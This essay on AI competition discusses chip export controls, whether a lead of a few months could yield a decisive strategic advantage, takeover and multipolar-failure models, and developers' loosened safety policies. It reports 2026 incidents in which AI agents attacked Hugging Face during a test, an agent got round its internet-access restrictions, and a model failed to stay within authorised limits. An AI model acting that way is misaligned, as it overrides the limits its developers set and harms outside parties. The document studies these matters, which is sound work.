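The United States restricted exports of advanced chips to China in October 2022, but Chinese companies could still rent them in other countries. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimates that remote access could provide a quarter of China's AI computing power by the end of 2026 and a third a year later, according to Business Standard's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*. Kratsios said Moonshot had used servers in Thailand containing Nvidia's GB300 chips, probably for training.

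A US Commerce Department rule on exports of advanced AI chips took effect on 19 November 2026. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that a supplier needs a licence if it knows its chips are going to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that will provide more than a set amount of computing power to a company headquartered in China. The limit applies to the combined computing power of linked data centres, so an operator cannot avoid it by dividing a customer's work among them. Most shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil also need a licence.

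The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its arithmetic. This equals about 750 H100s, or about 330 of the more advanced chips that VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips* uses for comparison. SpaceXAI, the smallest user in the table above, had more than 800 times the limit.

The limit still allows serious research. An H100 can perform roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second at the precision common in training. At 40 percent of that speed, 750 of them would need about five months to perform the 4.0 × 10²⁴ operations that Epoch attributes to DeepSeek's R1. A developer could therefore rent enough chips to repeat R1, the Chinese breakthrough of January 2025, but far too few to keep up with the American developers of 2026.

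Moonshot appears especially exposed to the rule because it rents the computing power it trains on and prefers overseas providers. A Reuters source said that capacity inside China could not replace what Moonshot would lose, and that its next flagship model, Kimi K4, might slip to mid-2027. Moonshot has looked for computing power in Europe, but the rule applies to American chips there too. A source also cited the rule as a reason Z.ai's GLM-5.5 might slip into 2027.

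These are expectations rather than measured effects. Operators that already served Chinese customers have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain licences, and the government may grant some. The policy analyst Ryan Fedasiuk told Hindustan Times that everything would depend on enforcement (*US curbs open up to scrutiny key pathway Chinese AI labs use*). He also said that the Commerce Department's lawyers had once concluded that the department had no authority to license computing power located overseas, so the rule may be open to legal challenge.

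### Chinese chips and Chinese methods

Some Chinese developers are trying to do without American chips. In a commentary, Gul reports that Meituan trained LongCat 2.0 entirely on Chinese hardware, but gives no technical details. If so, a company can build a popular model without Nvidia, though LongCat's popularity doesn't mean it is near the frontier. DeepSeek is adopting Huawei's Ascend chips and rewriting its software to run on them, according to Tom's Hardware.

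DeepSeek's move from Nvidia's chips to Huawei's is probably incomplete. In a November social media post, Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, claimed that DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Ant Group had all developed their latest models on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which American companies may not export to China. The post is weaker evidence than a technical report, but the claim is plausible. A developer can train on smuggled or rented Nvidia chips while it prepares to use Huawei's.

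Measured by total rated speed, Huawei's chips now give China more AI computing power than Nvidia's do, but a single Huawei chip is much slower than one of Nvidia's. On the specifications Tom's Hardware gives, a developer would need roughly 18 to 25 of Huawei's forthcoming Ascend 950DT chips to match the rated speed of one Nvidia Rubin. China has plenty of electricity to run the extra chips, but Qian points out that it is still short of advanced chips and memory.

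The evidence for independence is stronger for training methods. In 2024, DeepSeek published GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning in which the model writes several answers to the same question, a grader scores them, and training makes the answers that beat the group's average more likely. This removes the need for a second large model to predict how good each answer will be. Developers outside China adopted the method, so Chinese and foreign developers have borrowed ideas from each other. A company that can invent such methods would keep improving its models even if it lost access to American ones.

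### Who could reduce the number of poles?

The American government has the most direct means of removing developers from the group that is within nine months of the frontier. By refusing licences for rented chips, it could push out Moonshot and perhaps Z.ai. Alibaba would probably be harder to push out because it runs its own cloud business. But restrictions also give Chinese developers a stronger reason to buy chips from Huawei, and the open-weight models that people have already downloaded would remain available.

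Nvidia can act faster than a government, and recently has. Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms’ remote access* reports that in November Nvidia told data centre operators that at least 51 percent of their business must come from customers outside China. After the new rule appeared, Nvidia reportedly told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping servers to the four South-East Asian countries on the list. It could put similar pressure on most American developers, but much less on Google.

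A cloud company would find it harder to force out OpenAI or Anthropic. Each has several suppliers, and any that refused to serve it would lose a very large customer. The threat would be more serious during a chip shortage, when no other cloud had enough to spare to replace the lost capacity.

A halt in production at TSMC would slow nearly every developer's growth but would not necessarily eliminate any of them. Existing chips would keep running, so the companies that already had the most chips would keep their advantage.

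Anthropic and OpenAI have less power over Chinese developers than a chip supplier does, because blocking distillation works only if every developer with a strong model blocks it. Anthropic found one network of resellers that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and replaced any that Anthropic banned. Moonshot can apparently switch to distilling another company's model when one company improves its defences, but it has no comparable substitute for thousands of rented Nvidia chips.

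## Could a lead of a few months still become decisive?

A lead of four to nine months could become decisive, but probably only if AI first sped up general technological progress to dozens of times its pace in the industrial era. The leader would also have to keep its lead as progress accelerated, and researchers disagree about whether it could.

### Thirty years compressed into months

Most people who doubted a sudden jump in AI also doubted that one project could gain a decisive strategic advantage. Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, accepted gradual progress but disputed that conclusion. He assumed that the future would be "like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster", a slogan he attributed to Christiano. Even then, he thought there was at least a 30 percent chance that a single project or AI would be able to gain such an advantage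 if it chose to.

Kokotajlo started with military history. He estimated that on several occasions in the last 300 years, the strongest country would have had about a 90 percent chance or better of beating the entire world of 30 years earlier, the same odds that a 400-point rating lead gives a chess player. He guessed that the Germany of 1939 could have beaten the whole world of 1910. At sea, iron-hulled steamships made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete within ten years. But no country ever got 30 years ahead of its contemporaries, because a few great powers always stayed close enough to keep one another in check.

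Kokotajlo reasoned that if progress ran ten times faster, a lead of three years should bring as large an advantage as 30 years once did. If it ran a hundred times faster, a lead of 0.3 years, or less than four months, would be enough.

People often objected that a project could gain a decisive lead only by innovating faster than the rest of the world combined. Kokotajlo answered that it could instead keep its own discoveries secret while using everyone else's. In an invented example, ten projects each make ten discoveries a year. Nine of them each publish eight and keep two secret, while the leader keeps all ten secret. After a year, the leader can use 82 discoveries and each competitor can use 74, although the competitors made 90 of the 100. After three years, the gap has grown from 8 discoveries to 24.

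This works only if the project can keep its secrets. Kokotajlo expected leaks and spying to increase only a little, because AI companies would still employ people and use much the same computer networks. The Soviet Union had spies inside the American atomic bomb programme but still needed four more years to build its own bomb. A secretive project would also need funding, and he pointed out that DeepMind's parent company was covering its losses of around a billion dollars a year.

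He imagined the leading companies "going quiet" early in the acceleration, with the leader a year ahead. Leaks, spying and sales might then cut its lead to six months, which he thought would be worth 15 to 150 years of industrial-era progress. That figure doesn't follow from his premise that progress would be 10 to 100 times faster than in the industrial era, which makes six months worth 5 to 50 years. Six months would be worth 30 years or more only if progress were at least 60 times faster.

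The historical premise is also uncertain, and Kokotajlo noted that he was no historian. A German army sent back to 1910 would have left behind the refineries and trade that kept it supplied. A technological lead of decades can also win battles without giving its holder lasting control. When the United States invaded Afghanistan in 2001, its opponents relied heavily on weapons from the Soviet war of the 1980s, yet the US-backed government fell twenty years later.

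Kokotajlo also considered whether the other projects could unite against the leader and withhold their technology from it. He thought such a coalition would be harder to organise than a trade embargo, because AI research depends on a few unusually able people talking face to face. He added that a successful coalition would itself count as a project with a decisive advantage. He thereby partly conceded the objection, since power shared among many companies or governments is much less dangerous than power held by one. But the coalition would have to keep its discoveries from the leader, and large groups are usually worse at keeping secrets than single companies.

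### How much faster progress would have to be

A lead meets Kokotajlo's standard if its length, multiplied by the speed of progress relative to the industrial era, is at least 30 years. The table applies this standard to the lags between developers and to the seven weeks that a typical leading model has held the top score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).

| Lead | Speed needed, relative to the industrial era |
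|---|---|
| 9 months | 40 times |
| 7 months | about 51 times |
| 4 months | 90 times |
| 7 weeks | about 224 times |

These speeds would transform the economy as well as AI. If output in the industrial era grew by 2 percent a year, it doubled every 35 years. At 40 times that speed it would double in under eleven months, and at 90 times in less than five. Both doublings would be faster than the one-year doubling that Christiano used to mark the end of a slow takeoff. So a nine-month lead could become decisive on Kokotajlo's terms, but only in a world that AI had already changed enormously.

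The 30-year figure is also based on great powers, which were already large parts of the world. A company that spends a billion dollars a year accounts for about 1/100,000 of world output, and would have to double about 17 times to match world output. Better technology can make up for some of the difference, but a company needs a much longer lead than a great power does to defeat everyone else by force.

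Christiano agreed that a major country could pull ahead technologically and then win a war easily, but he doubted that a company could. In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, Kokotajlo replied that he imagined a company taking over the American government through technologically enhanced lobbying and activism, not fighting it, usually after the company's own AI had taken over the company. This route needs much less military power, but the 30-year comparison doesn't help estimate how long a lead it would require.

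### Kokotajlo's mistake

Kokotajlo wrote the review to withdraw his central argument. He had confused a lead measured in discoveries with one measured in time. A project that is 100 discoveries ahead has a one-year lead if its competitors make 100 discoveries a year. If they speed up to 1,000 a year, the same 100 discoveries give it a lead of just over five weeks.

He compared projects that share none of their discoveries to identical cars that accelerate onto a motorway three seconds apart. The distance between the cars grows as they speed up, but the second car reaches each point three seconds after the first. If the leader instead gets 90 percent of its new ideas from public research, it is as though a strong wind were pushing both cars. The distance between them still grows slightly, but the gap in seconds shrinks greatly.

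Keeping a three-year lead through a tenfold acceleration would then be almost as hard as turning a three-year lead into a 30-year one would have been during the twentieth century. When a reader replied that a gradual takeoff could still produce a decisive advantage, Kokotajlo agreed that it was possible. But he thought his corrected argument pointed towards nearly the opposite of his original conclusion, at least where many projects contribute to progress.

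He made an exception for a company that did 30 percent of the strategically relevant research when a takeoff lasting several years began, which he thought would probably be enough for a decisive advantage. Computing power gives a very rough idea of how close any company is to that share. At the end of 2025, OpenAI used only about 9 percent of the world's AI computing power, but it and Google DeepMind each used more than a quarter of what the five large American developers used. If those five do nearly all the research that matters, two companies were already close to 30 percent. But as many as three companies could each do 30 percent of the research, so a share that size can't be decisive unless it is also well above the next company's.

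### Does a lag shrink as progress speeds up?

There are two simple views of how a lag changes when AI speeds up research. In the first, the lag stays at, say, seven months, and the follower falls further behind in capability because more progress fits into those months. In the second, AI speeds up everything equally, including the spread of discoveries, so a tenfold acceleration cuts seven months to three weeks. In that case, the leader gets no closer to Kokotajlo's standard, however fast progress becomes.

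The truth is probably somewhere in between. AI can speed up research more easily than the movement of staff between companies, the construction of data centres or the work of human spies. But followers also have AI, which can help them understand a published method or reproduce a competitor's product. The result depends heavily on how much the lag shrinks each time the pace of progress doubles. The table shows the result for a seven-month lag, with the present pace of technology taken as the industrial pace.

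| Fall in the lag each time speed doubles | Speed at which the lead meets Kokotajlo's standard |
|---|---|
| None | about 51 times |
| 16 percent | about 190 times |
| 29 percent | about 2,600 times |
| 50 percent | never |

If lags shrink even modestly as AI progress speeds up, progress must be much faster for a lead to become decisive. For example, if each doubling of speed cut the lag by 29 percent, a decisive lead would need an acceleration far beyond the range Kokotajlo considered.

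### Testing it on open-weight models

AI progress has already sped up once, so Epoch AI's data allow a rough test of whether faster progress shortens lags. Epoch estimates that the ECI frontier rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterwards. If lags shrank in proportion, they should have almost halved. But at first sight, the lag between closed and open-weight models stayed the same or grew. Open-weight models trailed closed ones by an average of three months between January 2023 and October 2025, and by four months between January and May 2026.

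The evidence is weaker than it looks, because the earlier period includes 15 months before the acceleration and 19 months after it. The frontier therefore advanced by an average of about 12 points a year over that period, so the two periods' speeds differ by only about a quarter. The table shows what each view predicts for 2026, starting from the earlier period's averages of three months and 7 points.

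| | Lag in 2026 | Gap in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| If the lag stays fixed | 3 months | 8.8 points |
| If the lag shrinks in step with speed | 2.4 months | 7 points |
| Measured by Epoch AI | 4 months | 8 points (90 percent interval 7 to 11) |

The gap in points fits both views. The lag in months is evidence against a shrinking lead, especially because Epoch's 2026 rule for catching up was more generous. But the two predictions differ by less than three weeks, and one late or early release could easily move the average by more than that.

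Other measurements suggest that the gap between open models and the frontier depends more on individual releases than on how fast the frontier moves. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found that the gap was smallest around January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1. That was well after the frontier sped up, and the gap later grew again. The analysis put open models 4 to 6 months behind on public tests and 8 to 10 months behind on private ones.

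Chinese developers' lag, however, shrank after progress accelerated. They took fourteen months to pass GPT-4, which came out before the acceleration, but only about eight to match o3, which came out after it. That is roughly the drop we would expect if the lag shrank in proportion to the speed of progress. But most of these developers had only just started building large language models in 2023, so they would probably have caught up quickly even without the acceleration.

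The 2024 acceleration is also limited as evidence about a future one, because the two could have different causes. Epoch AI found that progress had accelerated on three of its four measures, apparently because of reasoning models, which brought a one-off jump in performance as well as faster progress. Competitors soon learned to build their own reasoning models. If a developer instead sped up by using AI systems as researchers and kept those systems to itself, its competitors would gain much less from the acceleration.

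The test gives weak evidence that lags don't shrink as fast as progress accelerates. It covers an acceleration of at most twofold, while a lead of a few months would need an acceleration of 40-fold or more to become decisive.

### When AI speeds up AI research

Automated AI research is the most likely way for one developer to speed up without its competitors. *The Three Main Doctrines on the Future of AI*, by Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, describes a "dominance doctrine", the view that this automation would make even a small lead impossible to overcome. According to this view, the pace of progress would come to depend only on how good a developer's AI is at research. The best AI would improve fastest and its lead would keep growing, until its owner could build weapons that left everyone else defenceless. The paper does not endorse this view. Amadori and one of his three co-authors work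 for ControlAI, which campaigns against superintelligence.

As with the two cars, the gap in capability can grow while the lag stays the same. If two developers' AIs improve in the same way and one starts seven months later, it will always be seven months behind. But a fixed lag could be decisive if improvement became fast enough. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an AI first doubles its capability in six months and that each later doubling takes half as long as the one before. When the follower starts, the leader is about 2.5 times as capable. Just over four months later, the leader is almost ten times as capable as the follower.

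Limited computing power might prevent such rapid improvement. Researchers have to run experiments, and an AI that thinks of ideas faster may still have to wait for the results. Forethought, a research organisation, argues that it is plausible, though not certain, that better software would keep speeding up progress even without more hardware. Past efficiency gains have let developers run the same experiment or training run with less computing power, so each improvement could also speed up the search for the next.

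In *AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in 2025, a fictional American company uses its AI to speed up its research. Its competitors are three to nine months behind. Lags between real developers are about that long, so the scenario relies mainly on how fast research accelerates, not on an unusually long lead.

Until recently there was little good evidence on how much AI was speeding up AI research. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, thought AI had made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not by enough to accelerate progress much. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's assessment of the risks from automated research and found the assessment's conclusion inadequately supported. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey, which METR thought too small and too loosely worded to be informative. METR also criticised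 Anthropic for overlooking that AI could speed up research substantially before automating all of it.

METR then ran its own investigation, with access to Anthropic's staff and internal data from 12 August to 29 October. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR concluded that by October Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it thought the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. It attributed about 80 percent of the acceleration to AI, but considered this number very uncertain too. On these estimates, Anthropic would gain an extra year of progress each year, with AI accounting for about 0.8 of that year.

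METR based the estimate mainly on Anthropic's own version of the ECI. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that scores on this index had grown at 1.9 times their earlier rate since October 2025, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the change. Staff said Anthropic's best internal model made them about 12 times as productive, but METR gave this very little weight. People answered casually in a chat channel, and faster individual work doesn't speed up the whole company by as much.

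The estimate might be too high, because the index covers tasks that are easy to check and because progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. METR also said that people were still directing the research and AI was mostly assisting them. It saw no major obstacle to further progress over the next twelve months, but had little confidence in that forecast and had changed its mind about possible obstacles several times.

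Some observers found the result alarming. thezvi wrote in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that progress was several months ahead of the *AI 2027* timeline, and that a naive extrapolation put fully self-improving AI less than a year away. He added that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. But a twofold speed-up in AI research is still far from technology in general advancing 40 to 90 times faster than in the industrial era. Even if the two kinds of progress were the same, the speed would have to double at least four more times.

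The effect on Anthropic's lead depends on how much its competitors have sped up. Suppose two developers start level, and one works at 1.9 times the old pace while the other works at 1.3 times. After a year, the slower one needs about five and a half months to reach the point where the faster one is now. If both work at 1.9 times the old pace, neither gets ahead. METR's investigation covered only Anthropic, but OpenAI also uses its own models for research, so Anthropic's speed advantage over OpenAI is probably much smaller than its speedup over its own past pace.

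### A lead long enough for an attack

A lead could be decisive without a 30-year advantage if its holder could disable its competitors before they were ready to defend themselves. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein model this for two AIs that both seek power. The first starts planning an attack as soon as it is able, and the second starts preparing its defence as soon as it reaches the same level. The first AI wins if

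attack time < lag + defence time

The length of the takeoff makes no difference in this model because it is the same for both AIs. With a seven-month lag and a defence that takes one month, any attack that takes less than eight months succeeds. With a seven-week lag and a two-week defence, the attack must take less than nine weeks.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein also calculate the first AI's chance of winning when nobody knows the exact times. If the lag averages 60 units of time, the attack 6 and the defence 3, the first AI wins almost every time. If the lag averages 15, the attack 30 and the defence 3, it wins about 0.3 percent of the time. The length of the lag is therefore informative only when compared with the length of the attack.

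The model probably makes a takeover look too easy, because the only defence it includes is the one the second AI has to build from nothing. Governments already have armies, nuclear weapons and people who can disconnect computers. An attacker would have to overcome these too, and perhaps destroy or disable several countries' nuclear weapons before anyone could use them. Amadori and colleagues list missile defences and cyberattacks on nuclear weapons among the advances that supporters of the dominance doctrine expect. If these took years to build and install, a lead of a few months would not be enough, even for a developer whose AI was much better at designing them.

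### Models that the public cannot use

All these calculations use lags between released models, but a developer's real lead also depends on models it has not released. Counting one such model changes which developer was ahead in April 2026. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April but did not make it generally available. By scaling01's estimate, it was about as capable as GPT-5.5 Pro, which OpenAI released on 23 April. On that estimate, Anthropic reached this level about two weeks before OpenAI, although its first generally available model at this level, Claude Fable 5, came about six weeks after OpenAI's.

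A developer can also release a model without all of its abilities. Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (September 2026) that only a small group of testers would get the full hacking abilities of GPT-6 Astra. Tests of the public version therefore understate OpenAI's own hacking ability, which would matter a great deal if a leader wanted to attack its competitors.

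METR estimated a larger speed-up than the 1.7 times Anthropic had calculated, because METR included newer models that Anthropic had not released. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic had finished training three of these, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, between July and October. According to thezvi, someone who looked only at public models could argue that progress had jumped once, at Mythos, without any change in its rate.

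Withholding a model can lengthen a lead as well as hide it. The developer's own researchers can use the model for months before competitors have anything similar, and nobody outside can distil it. But the developer gives up the revenue from selling access. Frontier developers now need far more computing power than DeepMind did in 2019, so one that withheld its best models for years would need very patient investors or government funding.

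Anthropic is also keeping some of its methods secret, as Kokotajlo expected leading companies to do. It removed from the published report most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, said the causes of the speed-up were commercially sensitive. He also said that publishing them could give other developers "a roadmap", which he argued would make the risks worse. This secrecy leaves competitors less to copy, so a larger share of Anthropic's progress stays inside the company. By Kokotajlo's corrected argument, that makes a lead more likely to last. The size of Anthropic's lead is unknown, because METR had no comparable access to the unreleased models of OpenAI or Google.

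## Did competition make developers less careful?

Competition has made the leading developers less willing to promise to be cautious regardless of what their rivals do. It is harder to show that competition has made them less careful in practice. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each stopped some work for safety reasons, even though they were closely matched.

### A race in which precautions cost speed

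*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) uses a small mathematical model to examine whether racing makes developers careless. In the model, *n* teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random ability *c* between 0 and a maximum *µ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

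Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. At *e* = 0 the team doesn't mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The maximum *µ* determines how much ability matters compared with recklessness. If *µ* is 1, the weakest possible team can match the strongest by dropping every precaution while the strongest keeps all of its own. If *µ* is 10, recklessness rarely changes the winner.

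Take two teams with *µ* = 1 and *e* = 1, and suppose at first that neither knows how able anyone is, including itself. If a team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/*µ*, and winning is worth *s* × *e* more to it than losing. But it also adds ε to the risk of disaster in the cases it would have won anyway, which are 1/*n* of the total. The gain and the loss balance when

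*s* = *µ* / (*e* × *n*)

For the two teams, this gives a safety level of 0.5 and a 50 percent chance of disaster. Each team still wins half the time, as it would have if both had taken every precaution, so neither gains anything from the extra risk.

The risk of disaster rises when teams know more about their abilities. Suppose two teams have abilities of 0.7 and 0.4. If each team knows only its own ability, it chooses a safety level of *s* = *c* / (*en* − *e* + 1), which here is half its ability. The stronger team then wins with a safety level of 0.35 and causes a disaster 65 percent of the time. If both teams know both abilities, the stronger team has to cut its precautions until the weaker one has nothing to gain by overtaking it. That happens when *s* equals the difference in ability divided by *e*, or 0.3, and the chance of disaster is 70 percent.

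The table gives the chance of disaster averaged over all possible abilities, calculated from the model with *e* = 1.

| Maximum ability *µ* | Teams | Nobody knows any team's ability | Each knows its own | Everybody knows everybody's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 5 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 5 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 10 | 2 | 0% | 1.3% | 10% |
| 10 | 5 | 0% | 0.5% | 22% |

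Extra teams usually make the race more dangerous, except when ability matters a great deal and each team knows only its own ability. In that case only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against four others than against one. Lower enmity always reduces the danger. With two teams and *µ* = 1, halving enmity (*e*) removes the danger completely if no team knows any team's ability, including its own, and reduces it from 67 to 42 percent if every team knows the ability of both.

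In the model, when abilities are public, the number of teams matters only because it affects how close the second team is to the leader. The average gap between the best two teams is *µ* / (*n* + 1), where *µ* is the range of abilities and *n* is the number of teams. That is a third of the range with two teams and a sixth with five. A dozen teams far behind the leader would not change its behaviour. If the model is right, the two developers within three months of the frontier in June 2026 put more pressure on each other than the six others within nine months put on them.

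Real developers are probably closest to the public case, since they publish test scores, though they keep some AI models private. The model's greatest simplification is its assumption that one AI decides everything, so no customer, court or voter can punish a careless team afterwards. Companies that expect to sell AI for years have more to lose from carelessness than the teams in the model.

### When caution pays

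In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, who all worked at OpenAI, asked what happens when such punishments exist. They pointed out that drug companies also gain from being first to market, yet generally do not race to the bottom on safety. They thought the most plausible reason was that regulators, courts and customers make unsafe drugs expensive for the companies that sell them.

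They expected these pressures to be weaker for AI. Buyers cannot easily tell how safe a model is, and its developers may not know either. Many of the people a model harms will not be the developer's customers. A company also cannot pay out more than it owns, so it has too little financial reason to worry about a catastrophe whose damages would far exceed its assets. Strict regulation may also lead developers to move abroad.

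Askell and colleagues describe the resulting choice as a game between two companies, each of which can be careful or careless. Let *p* be the chance that the other company is careful. Being careful is the better choice if

*p* × *a* + (1 − *p*) × *b* > *p* × *c* + (1 − *p*) × *d*

where *a* is what a company gets if both are careful, *b* if it alone is careful, *c* if it alone is careless and *d* if neither is careful. Suppose, with invented numbers, that these are worth 8, 0, 10 and 3. Carelessness then pays better whatever the other company does, and both end up with 3 when they could have had 8.

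If fines and lawsuits cost a careless company 2.5 points, caution becomes the better choice for any company that thinks its rival is more than 50 percent likely to be careful too. In this example, a moderate penalty makes companies careful only if they trust each other enough. But if the race is so close that being the only careless company is worth one point more, no amount of trust makes caution the better choice.

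Askell and colleagues also doubted that being first is always an advantage. Followers can copy a leader's research and learn from its mistakes, and if this helps them enough, companies have little reason to hurry. If the competition has no end point, companies will interact repeatedly, which makes cooperation easier because each can punish the other for failing to cooperate.

In 2020, Allan Dafoe, who directed a centre for AI governance at the Future of Humanity Institute, extended the argument beyond safety. He wrote that intense competition can erode anything people value if giving it up helps them win, and he offered privacy and relative equality as possible examples. A reader objected that competition often improves safety, since parents pay extra for safe baby products. Dafoe replied that he meant the part of safety that does not help a company win. He also described competitive pressure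 as how much an extra unit of effort raises the chance of winning. By this measure, pressure is very low for a company that is far ahead or hopelessly behind, and high for one that is level with its rival.

### Losing control without a winner

In these arguments, somebody still builds a dangerous AI by cutting corners. *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (Critch, 2021) described a disaster in which no single system or company is to blame.

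In his main story, several technology companies sell software that can do a manager's job. Companies that keep human managers fall behind, so most industries adopt the software. The most automated companies come to trade mainly with one another, and eventually they can mine, build and manufacture without anyone outside their network. They also sell people huge quantities of cheap goods, which makes it hard for a regulator to prove any harm. By the time people are sure that the companies' aims do not include human survival, people rely on the companies for basic needs and cannot shut them down. Production then gradually uses up the farmland, water and oxygen that people need but machines do not.

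Critch retold the story with different details, such as software replacing engineers before managers, or banks automating themselves instead of losing their business to digital currencies. Each version ends the same way because the pressure to produce more cheaply remains. He compared this to a group of friends walking to a restaurant. The group keeps going whoever is in front, and anyone who wanders off catches up. He concluded that fixing or switching off one company's AI would not be enough, because another company would take its place. People would also have to reduce the competitive pressure.

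Christiano, who had himself described a gradual loss of control, was not convinced that competition was the cause. He asked why an AI that really served its company's shareholders would end up using resources in ways that killed them. Competition may force companies to produce and invest as much as possible, but it does not determine what they do with the proceeds. He thought that preserving what people value would cost a company very little, and that a loyal automated chief executive would explain to the board where things were heading. The researcher Vanessa Kosoy likewise thought that the AIs in the story were simply misaligned. She argued that people whose AIs served them faithfully could ask those AIs to work out how to cooperate.

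Critch answered that the board would have told its automated chief executive to stop asking for guidance, because the meetings slowed the company down. Every board would wish that the others kept their meetings, but none could risk being the first to do so. He also treated alignment as a matter of degree, in which small shortfalls can compound. An AI might serve its owners 99.99 percent as well as it should, but 0.9999 multiplied by itself a million times is practically zero. He accepted that supporting humanity would be a small burden in the long run, but thought that companies that ignored human values could gain a serious advantage early on. He later estimated about a 50 percent chance that such interactions would cause human extinction, even after developers had made each AI system individually safe.

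A reviewer who considered the essay among the most important on AI risk still objected that the companies in Critch's story always adopt the most efficient method. Real companies can stay inefficient for years, and their customers can rebel. The story therefore works better as an explanation of how people could lose control than as a forecast that they will. It depends mostly on how much a careful company loses while the race is close, and AI developers' conduct gives some evidence of this.

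### Promises that depend on rivals

OpenAI's safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, sets out the safeguards the company requires before it releases a model with dangerous abilities. In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause that allowed it to adjust those requirements if another frontier developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the danger had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and check that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the risk of severe harm. It also promised to stay more protective than the other developer.

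A respectable argument for the clause is that withholding a dangerous ability prevents less harm if anybody can already get it from a rival. But the clause also makes OpenAI's standards depend on the least careful company near the frontier, and the chance that somebody is careless rises with the number of companies. As an illustration with an invented figure, if each rival had an independent 10 percent chance per year of releasing such a system, the chance of the clause coming into play within a year would be 10 percent with one rival. It would be about 52 percent with seven, the number OpenAI had within nine months of the frontier in June 2026.

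Anthropic made a larger change. Its Responsible Scaling Policy had committed it to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, whatever other companies did. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that commitment. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (February 2026), Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new policy relied on published safety plans and risk reports instead.

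This resembles the public case in the racing model, where the leader is more cautious when its lead is larger. In June, Anthropic and OpenAI were 0.3 points apart on the Epoch Capabilities Index. A promise to pause only with a significant lead would hardly have constrained Anthropic then. By late November, Anthropic was eight points ahead, which might count as significant.

Both documents are good evidence that competition influenced written policy, since the rules themselves mention rivals. They are much weaker evidence about conduct. A company can keep safeguards that its policy lets it drop, and it can neglect a promise it never formally withdraws. The documents also don't prove that competition forced any change, because a developer that wants to move faster to earn more revenue has an obvious reason to blame its rivals.

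### The pauses of 2026

Six months after Anthropic changed its policy, OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some of their work anyway. OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had stopped part of its latest models' training for two weeks, after its agents attacked the company Hugging Face during a test. Axios reported the pause in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (August 2026). OpenAI also held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August) that it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking ability and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

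OpenAI went further in September, after an agent got round the restrictions on its internet access. OpenAI said it would pause all other training and testing that involved tool use for its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (September 2026). It then shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, after the model did not reliably stay within what it was authorised to do in internal tests, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026).

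A two-week pause sets a developer back by only about half a point at the frontier's usual rate of progress. Giving up a flagship release sets it back further. Anthropic's eight-point lead opened up within weeks of OpenAI's decision to shelve its model. OpenAI accepted the risk of falling behind, though nobody outside the company can say how much of the gap that model would have closed.

These decisions are evidence against any simple version of the racing argument, in which a company with a close rival never stops. They fit the account by Askell and colleagues better. Caution was partly self-interested, because an agent that ignores its instructions is a poor product, and by September OpenAI faced a Senate inquiry over the attack.

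The timing also supports this reading. Anthropic loosened its policy in February and paused work in the summer, while the number of developers close to it barely changed, so the number of competitors cannot explain why the company behaved differently. The difference by summer was that models had caused real and public harm.

However, the companies stopped only after things had gone wrong. They might have tested their agents more carefully beforehand if they had not been in a hurry, but no public evidence establishes this. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, mentions ordinary industry-wide negligence as one possible explanation for the summer's attacks, and a monopolist can also be negligent, for example by setting up a test badly. Blaming competition would require evidence that a developer shortened a test or skipped a precaution because another company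 was about to release something.

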